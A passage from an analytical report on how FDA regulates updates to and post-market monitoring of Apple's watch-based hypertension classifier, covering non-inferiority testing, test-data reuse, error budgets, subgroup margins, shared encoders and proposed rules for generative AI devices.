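Apple's plan for HTNF instead compares every update with the initial release. Under this rule, update 2 in the table would be 4 points below the initial release, which is more than the margin allows. With 870 people and 10% disagreement, it would have about a one in 500 chance of passing.

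This rule prevents small losses from building up from one update to the next, but a candidate that should fail could still pass because any test can be wrong. If Apple tested 20 candidates that were each exactly 3 points worse than the initial release, and the test errors were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed.

The test may also need more participants over time, because the model will probably disagree with the initial release on more people as it changes. At 20% disagreement, the paired study would need about 1,740 people with hypertension, twice as many as at 10%.

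Comparing every update with the initial release also doesn't protect later improvements. Suppose one update raised HTNF's sensitivity to 50% and the next lowered it to 41%. The second update would be as good as the initial release and would probably pass, even though it would miss 9 more of every 100 people with hypertension than the version it replaced. This happened in the simulation by Feng and colleagues in which the candidates' performance rose and fell. The initial model scored about 70% on both measures. The policy that compared candidates with the initial model approved more than 40 versions and ended at about 75%, five points below the policy that compared them with the last version. The researchers therefore propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far.

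The initial release can also become a poor standard as the watch's wearers change. Suppose that release detected only 35% of cases among future wearers, perhaps because more of them were under 60. An update that detected 33% would then be within the margin, although 8 points below the 41% that Apple measured in 2025. A fixed minimum for sensitivity, applied alongside the comparison, would limit this kind of decline. Apple's full plan may include one, but the public summary doesn't mention it.

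A new clearance could also reset the allowance, if FDA cleared an updated version of HTNF and Apple named that version as the reference in a new plan. A 3-point loss under each of two plans would add up to 6 points, although FDA could review the feature's performance in between.

Finally, a limit on the overall loss doesn't limit the loss in each group, as the earlier example of older and younger wearers showed.

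### Reusing the same test data

Enrolling 3,300 people for every candidate model would be slow and expensive. A company may prefer to keep the recordings and cuff readings from one study and test each new model on them. The one-watch method makes this easy, because a new model can analyse old recordings. A new sensor needs new recordings, so the two-watch method is less prone to the problem of reusing old data.

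Reusing a test set is risky because the developer learns something about the people in it from each result. A developer who keeps the changes that pass and drops those that fail gradually fits the model to those people.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of whom worked at FDA, simulated this in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), using a test set of 100 people and 50 candidate models. The original model was already the best possible, so every change was a mistake. The simulated developer made small changes to the weights of irrelevant variables and learned only whether each model passed. Whenever one did, the developer changed the weights further in the same direction.

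In 75% of the simulations, the developer got at least one inferior model approved, although each test had an error rate of 10%. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

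Testing many models is enough to cause errors, even if the developer doesn't learn from the results. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the margin allowed. When the developer could release any candidate that passed a test with a 5% error rate, a harmful one got through 97.5% of the time. Dividing that rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

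Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found a similar problem in a large set of prediction tasks, some of them clinical. When the same data were used both to select an update and to confirm that it was an improvement, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on new data. Among updates with apparent gains of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. These figures come from a rule that accepts any measured improvement, which is weaker than Apple's test, so they don't estimate how often an HTNF update would go wrong.

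Apple's plans for HTNF and IRNF both include rules for reusing data and for sequestration (keeping test data away from the model's developers). Neither public summary states how many times Apple may use the same test set.

### Fresh data and its cost

Testing each update on new data prevents the model from adapting to one group of people. New data are easy to obtain when a computer can generate them. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an AI system that analyses bioequivalence studies, which test whether two versions of a drug behave alike in the body. Its developers check each update on newly drawn scenarios based on published studies. With this method, they rejected twelve updates that produced too many false claims at sample sizes that a fixed set of tests did not cover. Apple cannot generate its test data by computer because it needs pulse recordings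 and cuff readings from real people.

Balachandran proposes running both versions on unlabelled data and checking the correct answer only for cases on which they disagree. This could reduce the number of cuff readings. In his experiments, audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when the auditor labelled cases whether or not the versions disagreed. If the versions disagree rarely enough, the method needs no labels.

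For HTNF, this would mean asking for cuff readings mainly from people whom only one version had flagged. Apple would have to collect those readings after the month of pulse data, by which time a person's blood pressure might have changed. It would still need to know how many participants had hypertension to calculate sensitivity. Sensitivity could also fall by several points even if the two versions rarely disagreed. If 31% of participants had hypertension, and an update caused 1% of all participants to lose a correct notification, sensitivity would fall by about 3 percentage points.

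A cheaper option is to divide existing data more carefully. Sunaryono's method selects an update on one part of the data, tests it on another, then swaps the parts and repeats. It accepts an update only if the gain exceeds a margin after allowing for chance. Among accepted updates, the share that brought no improvement fell to 1.7% or less. But the method tests one update at a time, so it doesn't solve the problem of a developer reusing the same data for years.

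### Sharing one error budget

A company can also limit the total risk of error across a series of updates. If five planned updates split a total error rate of 2.5% equally, each gets 0.5%, and each paired test needs about 1,300 people with hypertension instead of 870.

When a company doesn't know how many updates it will make, it can give each one a smaller share than the last. Balachandran suggests dividing by the square of the update's number, which keeps the total finite however many updates there are. With a total of 2.5% and new participants each time, the first HTNF update would need about 1,000 people with hypertension, the fifth about 1,850 and the tenth about 2,200.

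Error budgets have to be stricter when tests reuse the same data. A developer may choose the next model based on whether the last one passed, so 15 tests can lead to 32,767 possible models. Dividing the error rate among all of them makes each test very hard to pass. In a simulation of mostly beneficial updates, Feng and colleagues found that this approach approved an average of two updates. Carrying the error allowance from each approved update over to later tests raised the average to 4.5. The average reached 5.5 when the developer also specified in advance how it expected to produce its models, which let the test account for how similar they were.

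Error budgets can delay good updates as well as stop bad ones. In one of the 2019 simulations, a developer kept retraining a model on more data. A policy that limited bad approvals ended with almost the same accuracy as one that approved everything, but its specificity averaged 86% over the whole period, compared with 93% for the other policy. Feng and colleagues concluded that an automatic policy can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

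These budgets also assume that the data don't change much over time, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. When the 2019 researchers simulated a population in which the better of two models kept changing, their policy averaged about 69% on both measures, compared with about 71% for leaving the original model in place.

### Separate margins for each group

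A plan can require an update to pass a separate test in each subgroup, so that a loss in one isn't hidden. Zhang and colleagues show that this doesn't require a stricter error rate for each test, because an update that does too much harm in one subgroup can be released only if it passes that subgroup's test, and the test's error rate already limits the chance of that.

Good updates fail more often when they must pass a test in every group. If four groups each have a test with 80% power and the results are independent, an equally good version passes all four only 41% of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried their method on models that recognise handwritten digits. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test examples and a 3-point margin, and every proposed update failed.

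For HTNF, a separate margin for people under 60 would be feasible. They made up about 81% of people with hypertension in the earlier illustration, so a study that included about 1,100 people with hypertension would have 870 under 60. Separate margins would be harder to test for smaller groups. Asian participants made up 10.9% of the people in Apple's main analysis. If hypertension was as common among them as in the whole study, Apple would need to analyse more than 25,000 people with the same mix of participants to get 870 Asian participants with hypertension.

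Apple could recruit more people from the smaller groups or accept a wider margin for them. A 10-point margin would require only about 80 people with hypertension in the group, but it would let the feature lose almost a quarter of its original 41% sensitivity. A 5-point margin would require about 310, which is realistic for a company that has already enrolled thousands of people in its studies.

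## Monitoring the classifier after release

A study before release covers a few thousand people for a limited time. After release, the wearers, the watches and the software all change, so the maker and FDA need a way to notice if the classifier gets worse. FDA's clearance letter to Apple for HTNF lists duties that continue while the feature is on sale. These duties work best for a device that visibly breaks, but a classifier can lose accuracy without a visible fault.

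### Complaints, injury reports and recalls

A complaint is any message alleging a problem with the quality, safety or performance of a released device. The maker has to record it, including any device identifier, and decide whether to investigate. ISO 13485, the basis for FDA's quality rules since February 2026, also requires makers to gather feedback on products in use and correct the causes of faults. It doesn't require them to measure a classifier's sensitivity again. FDA investigators can now ask for a company's internal audits and management reviews, which the old rules generally let companies withhold.

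A maker must also report to FDA, generally within 30 days, any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

A maker that corrects or withdraws a product to reduce a health risk generally has to tell the FDA within 10 working days. For a watch feature, a recall could be a software update that fixes the fault, without anyone returning a watch.

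| Duty | What triggers it | A wearer with hypertension who got no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint handling | Someone tells Apple that the feature has a problem | Counts if the wearer finds out and complains |
| Adverse event report | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one | Might count after a stroke, if someone linked late treatment to the watch |
| Corrective action | Apple finds the cause of a fault | One missed case rarely points to a fault |
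| Report of a correction or recall | Apple acts to reduce a health risk | Counts only if Apple traces missed cases to a problem and fixes it |

Most missed cases would never lead to a report. Hypertension rarely causes symptoms, so a wearer who gets no alert has no obvious reason to complain. If a doctor later finds high blood pressure, it may not occur to either of them that the watch missed it. The hypertension notification feature (HTNF) missed 59% of the people with hypertension in Apple's own study, so a single missed case isn't evidence of a malfunction.

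*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a report about one patient doesn't show whether a classifier's probabilities are accurate. If the classifier gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction may still have been sound, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong.

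Hospitals are more likely than watch wearers to discover a missed case. In one report the researchers describe, a patient had serious chest pain after a negative result from a HeartFlow heart analysis, and a scan then showed that the result was wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, although it traced the mistake to an analyst rather than the software. The hospital had a recorded result and a second test to compare it with, whereas a watch wearer who gets no alert usually has neither.

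### What FDA's databases contain

Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 and linked them to 943 reports in MAUDE, the agency's public database of adverse events. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. They also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but the four largest device types in their table account for only 82%.

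About 91% of the reports were for malfunctions. Two were for deaths, and the text of neither report indicated that the device was responsible. Every report lacked the event's location, and 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices generally. The database also doesn't show how many people use each device, so a product with many reports may simply be popular or have a manufacturer that reports problems diligently.

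The study's 20 device types did not include Apple's ECG or heart rhythm software. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for IRNF's device type, which also includes a Fitbit product, showed one report as of April 2026. That report, from 2025, involved no symptoms, and the page doesn't identify the product. RegDataLab lists no recalls or inspections for Apple. But IRNF missed 16 of the 140 people with AFib in its 2021 study, so it has almost certainly missed many more among its users. The near absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that the feature works well.

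Recalls are a second source of information about problems after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%), including 109 recalls for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

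The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for other factors. They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster, but they can't test this explanation with their data. The study excludes software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so it could miss problems that companies fixed in routine updates.

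*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 903 devices that the FDA authorised up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The share recalled was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for those where information about a study was missing. The evidence that missing information had a separate effect was weak (adjusted hazard ratio 1.39, 95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52).

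Makers had recalled only 2.1% of software-only products, like HTNF, compared with 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware. Software may cause fewer problems, or its problems may be harder to see and easier to fix without a recall. Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Unless the search missed some reports, the makers of those devices probably learned of the problems in other ways, such as their own testing.

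An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found adverse event reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than those for 510(k) devices without AI. This could mean that AI devices are safer or that their errors are harder to notice.

### Who gets checked after an alert

Apple could check for a loss of accuracy itself by following up on its alerts. It encourages people who get a hypertension alert to measure their blood pressure with a cuff. If enough of them shared the results, Apple could estimate the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct.

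Suppose PPV fell from 71% to 65%. If Apple treated 71% as the known starting value, it would need to follow up about 460 alerts for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with the same 2.5% error rate as in the update tests. But the 71% is an estimate, with a confidence interval of 65.7% to 75.7%. Apple could avoid relying on it by comparing two periods after release, but would then need to follow up about 940 alerts in each.

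Apple could reach these numbers quickly. It forecast that it would correctly notify a million people in the first year, which implies nearly 4,000 alerts a day, including false ones. If only 1% of the people alerted completed and shared their cuff readings, Apple would have 940 results in less than a month.

However, the people who follow up may differ from those who don't. The review *Wearable health monitoring* gives figures for two large studies of irregular rhythm alerts. In the Apple Heart Study, only 450 of the 2,161 people notified (21%) returned an ECG patch that researchers could analyse. In a Chinese study of Huawei watches, 262 of 424 people followed up with a health provider, and 227 of them had AFib, a PPV of 87% among those checked. Among all 424, the PPV could range from 54%, if nobody else had AFib, to 92%, if everyone else did.

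Several changes could lower HTNF's measured PPV to 65% while the classifier stayed the same:

- People with false alarms might become a third more likely than people with hypertension to complete their cuff readings, perhaps because of a new reminder in the Health app.
- The share of users with hypertension might fall from 31% to 26%, for example if more young people turned the feature on.
- People whom HTNF correctly flags may get a diagnosis and stop using it, which leaves a group with less hypertension and more cases that are hard to detect.

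A fall in sensitivity is harder to find because people who get no alert are rarely tested. PPV can even rise when sensitivity falls, so anyone who looked only at PPV could mistake the change for an improvement. In the earlier example, where a sensor change lowered every score by a fifth of a standard deviation, sensitivity fell from 41% to about 34%. PPV would rise from 71% to about 75% because false alarms would also become less common.

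The direct way to measure the classifier's sensitivity after release is to give blood pressure cuffs to a random sample of users, whether or not they have had an alert. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 41% to 35% would require about 520 people with hypertension. If 31% of users have it, about 1,650 people would need to complete a month of readings, almost as many as Apple analysed in its main study.

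### What Apple can watch without diagnoses

Apple's description of the algorithm suggests several quantities that the company could monitor without knowing anyone's blood pressure.

| Measure | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of PPG segments that pass the signal filter | A sensor or watchOS change that reduces usable data | Clean signals that the model scores wrongly |
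| Distribution of risk scores | A shift on a new watch or software version | Scores with the same spread that no longer separate people with and without hypertension |
| Share of wearers who get an alert | A threshold that has become too strict or too lenient | Extra false alarms that offset extra missed cases |

A drop in the share of wearers who get an alert would reveal the sensor problem above. That share was 18% in Apple's study, and the lower scores would reduce it to about 14%. With 10,000 wearers on each version, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

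Tracking the alert rate would not reveal a model that both missed more cases and raised more false alarms. If sensitivity fell to 30% and the false alarm rate rose from 7.7% to 13%, about 18% of wearers would still get an alert. But positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, would fall to about 52%, so checking cuff readings would expose the problem.

The two measures are more useful together. Multiplying the alert rate by PPV gives the share of all wearers who get a correct alert, which also equals the share with hypertension multiplied by sensitivity:

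alert rate × PPV = prevalence × sensitivity

In Apple's study, about 12.9% of participants had hypertension and were flagged by the classifier. After the sensor change, that share would fall to about 10.6%. Apple couldn't tell from that fall alone whether sensitivity had dropped to 34% or the share of users with hypertension had dropped to 26%.

When Apple releases a new model, it could separate these explanations by first sending the model to a random half of compatible watches. Hypertension should be equally common in both halves, so fewer correct alerts in one half would mean lower sensitivity. Apple wouldn't need to test anyone who got no alert, provided that people in both halves are equally likely to follow up on an alert. This method doesn't work for a new watch, because the people who buy one may differ from those who keep an old one.

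A random release also wouldn't detect changes that affect both halves equally. Babic and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for instance because the average user is younger. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the disease changes. For example, a popular new drug might alter the shape of the pulse wave without lowering blood pressure. Score distributions can reveal covariate shift, though they don't show whether it has made the classifier less accurate. Detecting concept drift reliably requires measurements of people's actual blood pressure.

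### Which model sent the alert

All of these comparisons depend on knowing which version of the model produced each result. FDA requires medical devices to carry a unique device identifier, part of which is listed in a public database. The entry for IRNF's watch app, *Irregular Rhythm Notification feature 2.0* (AccessGUDID, 2022), gives the version as "Feature Version 2.x" in one field and "Version 2.0" in another, and lists only the 2021 submission. The iPhone app has a separate identifier with the same "2.x" label.

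The watch app's entry dates from March 2022, before FDA authorised Apple's plan for updating IRNF. If Apple retrained the classifier under that plan and called the new model version 2.1, the "Version 2.0" description would be out of date, but the "2.x" label would cover both models.

The full identifier can be more precise because, for downloaded software, it has to include a version number. The maker must display that number when the software starts or through a menu, so a wearer may be able to find the current version on their phone. But that doesn't identify the version that sent an alert six months ago, and Apple's public documents don't show whether the number changes whenever the model's weights do. RAPS (2024) reported that FDA's final guidance on change plans for AI devices added a section on version control.

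A doctor would find it even harder to work out which model produced an alert. HTNF's notification history shows that the wearer got an alert, but FDA's summary doesn't describe it as including a model version. The doctor would need to know which watch and software the patient had at the time, and would need a list from Apple matching them to models. Even that might not identify a single model, because each alert depends on a 30-day average. If a new model arrived on day 15, the average could combine scores from both models unless Apple restarted the window. Apple hasn't published how it handles this.

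The model version behind an alert matters much more for monitoring than for the patient's next step, which is to check their blood pressure with a cuff. If a faulty version with a PPV of 50% sent one in ten alerts and the rest came from versions with a PPV of 71%, the combined PPV would fall by only about two points, which Apple could easily mistake for chance. Storing the model version with each alert would make the fault much easier to find and let Apple include the version in any adverse event report.

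### Whether FDA should require monitoring

In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on the whole life cycle of AI devices, which it has not finalized. The draft recommends how and when makers should describe their post-market monitoring in a submission (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Two trade associations objected that it partly repeated existing guidance (McCarty, 2025, *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*).

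FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version of the guidance on its second-tier "B-list". FDA then made it a top priority in its fiscal 2027 plans, published on 1 October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final guidance will contain only recommendations, so it won't by itself oblige Apple to monitor HTNF's accuracy.

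In September 2025, FDA asked the public how companies measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It was interested in "strategies for identifying and managing performance drift" (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices* reports that the questions covered data sources, patient privacy and what should trigger a reassessment. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and FDA said the request didn't set new expectations for device makers.

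The agency can already order a post-market study of a class II device if its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. HTNF's clearance letter contains no such order, and lawyers could argue over whether a missed alert meets that standard.

Monitoring may become more important if FDA relaxes its checks before sale. The agency's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale and relying more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This change would protect patients only if the monitoring could detect a loss of accuracy, which adverse event reports on HTNF probably couldn't.

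The case for mandatory monitoring is that, without it, the company decides whether to look for a problem and whether to publish what it finds. Babic and colleagues propose that makers send FDA quarterly updates when they significantly change a model's training data or the conditions in which people use it. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Their proposal is stricter, but it would produce evidence of accuracy and not only a list of changes.

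Privacy is a serious objection to collecting every wearer's pulse recordings and blood pressure readings in one place. HTNF runs on the wearer's own watch and phone, so it can work without a central database, and so could much of the monitoring. Phones could send counts of alerts and ranges of scores, grouped by watch model and software version, without names or recordings. Apple would need individual cuff readings only from volunteers, who might not be typical of all users.

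Collecting counts is cheap once the software can send them. A cuff study of 1,650 people is realistic for Apple, which has already run a larger one, but it might cost a small developer more than its app earns. A small app might also produce too few alerts for the developer to detect a change in PPV.

FDA could reasonably require the counts for every cleared watch classifier but require a random cuff study only for features with very many users. HTNF would be an obvious candidate for both, because a six-percentage-point fall in its sensitivity would mean 60,000 more missed cases per million users with hypertension.

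## Regulating models that keep changing

Monitoring the hypertension notification feature by software version works only if the software has distinct versions. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has the same limit, because the maker has to test and lock each version before release. Neither approach suits a model that keeps learning on the wearer's own watch, one that shares most of its parameters with classifiers for other diseases, or one that answers questions in free text. Regulators have tried or proposed several alternatives, which vary by country, although Apple develops one watchOS for all countries.

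### A model that learns from its wearer

Two people with the same blood pressure can have different pulse waves, so a classifier that adapted to each wearer might be more accurate. The simplest way to adapt is to compare each wearer's risk scores with their earlier ones. For example, the watch could send an alert when a month's average score was half a standard deviation above the wearer's average for the previous six months. The formula would be the same on every watch, so a regulator could review it as a locked model with one extra input.

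But this rule would detect a rise in the score, not a high score. Someone who already had hypertension when they bought the watch would have a high baseline and might never get an alert. The rule would also miss a slow rise. A score that went up by 0.1 standard deviations each month would have risen by 2.4 after two years, but it would still be only 0.35 above the six-month baseline. FDA would have to decide whether detecting a rise is the same intended use as detecting hypertension.

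A model that adjusts its own weights is harder to review because FDA couldn't examine a different model on every watch. FDA would have to clear the learning procedure instead, including the starting model, the data it may learn from, how far the weights may move, and a check that restores the starting model if learning goes wrong. FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans could allow this, since a plan can include automatic changes that differ between patients. Apple's plans for its irregular rhythm and hypertension notification features both rule out learning during use.

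A clinical test of such a procedure would take much longer than HTNF's 30-day study. If the model learned for a year, participants would have to wear the watch for a year before the test month began, and the result would not show what happened in the second year.

The study could measure only the average performance of all the personal models. If learning raised sensitivity from 41% to 45% for nine in ten wearers with hypertension but cut it to 10% for the rest, average sensitivity would be 41.5%, and the procedure would look as good as the locked model. Checking watches one at a time could not identify the bad models, because each watch gives only one result a month. If a watch flagged a person with hypertension in three months out of six, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 12% to 88%.

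### One encoder for many diseases

HTNF's structure already allows a shared model. Apple trained the feature's deep network, or encoder, without any diagnoses, so the encoder's output could feed both the linear model for hypertension and similar small models, known as heads, for other diseases.

One encoder can support many health predictions. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple model trained on more than 2.5 billion hours of wearable data from 162,000 people and tested on 57 health-related tasks. The model used behavioural measures such as activity and sleep instead of raw pulse waves. Combining it with a PPG encoder improved the results. For pregnancy, the combined model reached an AUC of about 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. HTNF is not for pregnant users, so a shared encoder might detect people whom a feature should exclude.

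In *LSM-2*, Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues (2025) at Google trained a similar model on 40 million hours of data from several sensors. They found that night-time signals were especially useful for predicting hypertension. HTNF, by contrast, discards scores from sleep.

*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) went further, with a model that used one night of recordings to predict 130 conditions. Its C-index was at least 0.75 for each condition, meaning it correctly ordered at least three-quarters of comparable pairs of patients by risk. The recordings came from sleep laboratories, which also measure brain activity and breathing, so the model would probably do worse with data from a watch. None of these results amounts to a product. Apple's labels often came from participants' survey answers, and a model that ranks patients well can still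 give mostly false alarms for a rare disease.

Under current rules, FDA would clear each disease classifier separately. The encoder has no medical purpose of its own, because it only outputs a list of numbers that a classifier head must turn into a prediction. But it contains nearly all the parameters, and changing it changes every classifier that uses it.

For example, suppose an encoder describes a pulse segment with the numbers (2, 1), and a head multiplies them by the weights 3 and −1 and adds the results, giving a score of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. A retrained encoder might represent the same information in the opposite order, as (1, 2), and the old head would then give a score of 1. Swapping the weights restores the score to 5. The new encoder is no worse than the old one, but the old head doesn't work with it, so the maker has to refit every head and test it again.

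If ten diseases shared an encoder and each non-inferiority test had 80% power, an equally good update would pass all ten tests only about 11% of the time, assuming independent results. Raising the power of each test to 95% would increase this to about 60%, but each test would need about two-thirds more people. Rare diseases also make recruitment harder. The paired test of HTNF described earlier needed 870 people with hypertension. Finding that many people with a disease that affects two in a thousand would mean enrolling 435,000 people from the general population. The maker would therefore have to recruit through clinics, whose patients may be sicker than the wearers it hopes to find.

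The maker could avoid retesting by giving each classifier its own frozen copy of the encoder. This would use more memory and battery, and the older classifiers would not benefit from a better encoder.

Adding a disease to a classifier might require only a few hundred new weights, which the maker could send in a routine update. The legal change would be much larger, because a new disease means new indications and new clinical evidence. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association says the 510(k) route suits AI badly because it "caps the number of indications" a maker can seek at one time. If ten classifiers shared an encoder, a combined submission could spare FDA from reviewing it ten times. Each classifier would still need its own clinical test, since accuracy for hypertension doesn't show that the encoder can detect heart failure.

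### A model that answers in free text

A generative model, which creates text, images or other content, could explain a month of heart data on a watch or phone and answer follow-up questions. According to MedTech Dive, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative feature with personalised wellness recommendations to its over-the-counter sensors in 2024, and said that the feature needed no submission to FDA. General chatbots are mostly outside device rules too, but a product that offered to interpret signs of AFib would probably be a device.

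The FDA would then have to clear the model together with the company's instructions to it, the data it can look up and the filters on its answers. The intended use is hard to define because one conversation can move from sleep habits to chest pain. Even if a user could ask only 20 different questions at each turn, five turns would allow 3.2 million conversations.

Testing can show that dangerous answers are uncommon but not that they never occur. If a company tested 3,000 typical conversations and found no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million conversations a month would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers.

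The device maker may not control the model. If it rents the model from another company, that company can change the model without the device maker altering anything.

It isn't clear whether FDA has cleared a generative AI device. In September 2026 a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives a counterexample, UpDoc, which uses a large language model and received 510(k) clearance in December 2025. The two sources may define generative devices differently. According to Innolitics, UpDoc's language model handles the conversation but is backed by a fixed protocol.

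### Assessing the company instead of the product

One way to regulate software that keeps changing is to assess its developer. FDA tried this in the Software Precertification pilot, which began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung. The agency planned to appraise each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture". Under the plan, a company that did well could release lower-risk software after a shorter review, or none, and would share data on how the software performed in use.

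Certifying the company suits changing models because the certification would stay valid whichever model the company released. The main weakness is that a careful company can still make an inaccurate classifier. Apple followed a thorough process for HTNF, but only a clinical study could show that the feature missed 59% of people with hypertension.

In 2018 three Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, questioned whether FDA had the legal authority to run the pilot. Federal law requires the agency to assess the safety and effectiveness of devices, and has no category for a trusted developer. FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded in its final report that the approach was not practical under existing law. It suggested that fast-changing software could benefit from a new system, which Congress would have to create. The pilot also produced little evidence, because participation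 was voluntary and few products were available to test the shorter review.

Three months later Congress authorised PCCPs instead. FDA had already accepted some of these plans, the first in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Under a plan, the company runs its own tests, as it would have under precertification, but FDA first agrees to the tests for a particular product.

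### Examining a device like a doctor

In a discussion paper of August 2026, FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative devices, modeled on medical training. Medical schools and licensing boards can't test a doctor on every possible patient, so they examine a sample of skills and then supervise the doctor's work. On its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page, FDA states that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to adopt these ideas.

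The paper places each function on two axes of risk. One is the function's activity, which has four levels:

| Activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | A risk score for a future heart attack or stroke |
| Directs someone to act | Advice to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Prepares an order that a doctor must approve |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat |

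The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice on a cream for poison ivy is near the bottom, and advice on whether chest pain needs a hospital visit is near the top. Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke is riskier than prescribing antibiotics for strep throat, even if software does both autonomously.

Innolitics notes that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. A function for patients may rank higher on the consequence axis than one for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. This matters for watches because the wearer usually reads the result alone. FDA would also count excessive caution as a failure, since a chatbot that sent every worried wearer to hospital would do harm.

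Testing would have two stages. In the first, benchmarking, the company would run the finished product through many prepared cases to check, for example, whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose, calculates doses correctly and answers reworded questions consistently. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could use past patient data, run the software unseen alongside normal care, hire actors to play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study, which FDA would not require for every device.

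Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the paper also discusses what standard a device should meet. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two options: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The choice matters because half of clinicians do no better than the median, and a panel can catch mistakes its members would make alone.

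*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA would test the complete product, not the underlying model. But the paper suggests that FDA could learn more about rented models if their developers voluntarily gave it a confidential "master file" on matters such as training data and known failures. Device makers could refer to the file with permission, though Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that it would not authorise the model for any medical use. Few developers may volunteer, since a company that sells its model across industries gains little from disclosing details to a medical regulator. The file also wouldn't stop a developer from updating the model, and FDA asks whether contracts or technical controls could help device makers detect such updates.

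### Monitoring after a lighter review

In return for a lighter review before sale, FDA might expect makers to repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for a decline in performance. It also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision.

FDA's rules on manufacturing quality require makers to verify design changes, but a generative device can get worse without a design change. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out this gap and suggests that the rules may need updating. She also argues that FDA should first explain how makers should specify what a device with varied outputs must do, because the criteria for passing tests depend on that. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to accept monitoring after sale in place of evidence before sale, although its older guidance allows this.

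Innolitics, which advises companies on FDA submissions and would benefit from the change, strongly favours a shift from studies before release to monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release tests only one version in one population, and may bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is on sale and can find failures that nobody predicted.

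That argument is stronger for a chatbot than for HTNF. A clinician can read a conversation and see that the software ignored a description of chest pain, but when HTNF misses a case, only a cuff can reveal the mistake. Even for the chatbot, reviewers would not know whether the wearer had AFib unless somebody followed up. FDA has begun testing the idea in a limited pilot called TEMPO, in which some companies, including makers of generative devices, collect data in real use while exempt from authorisation before sale.

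### The split in the comments

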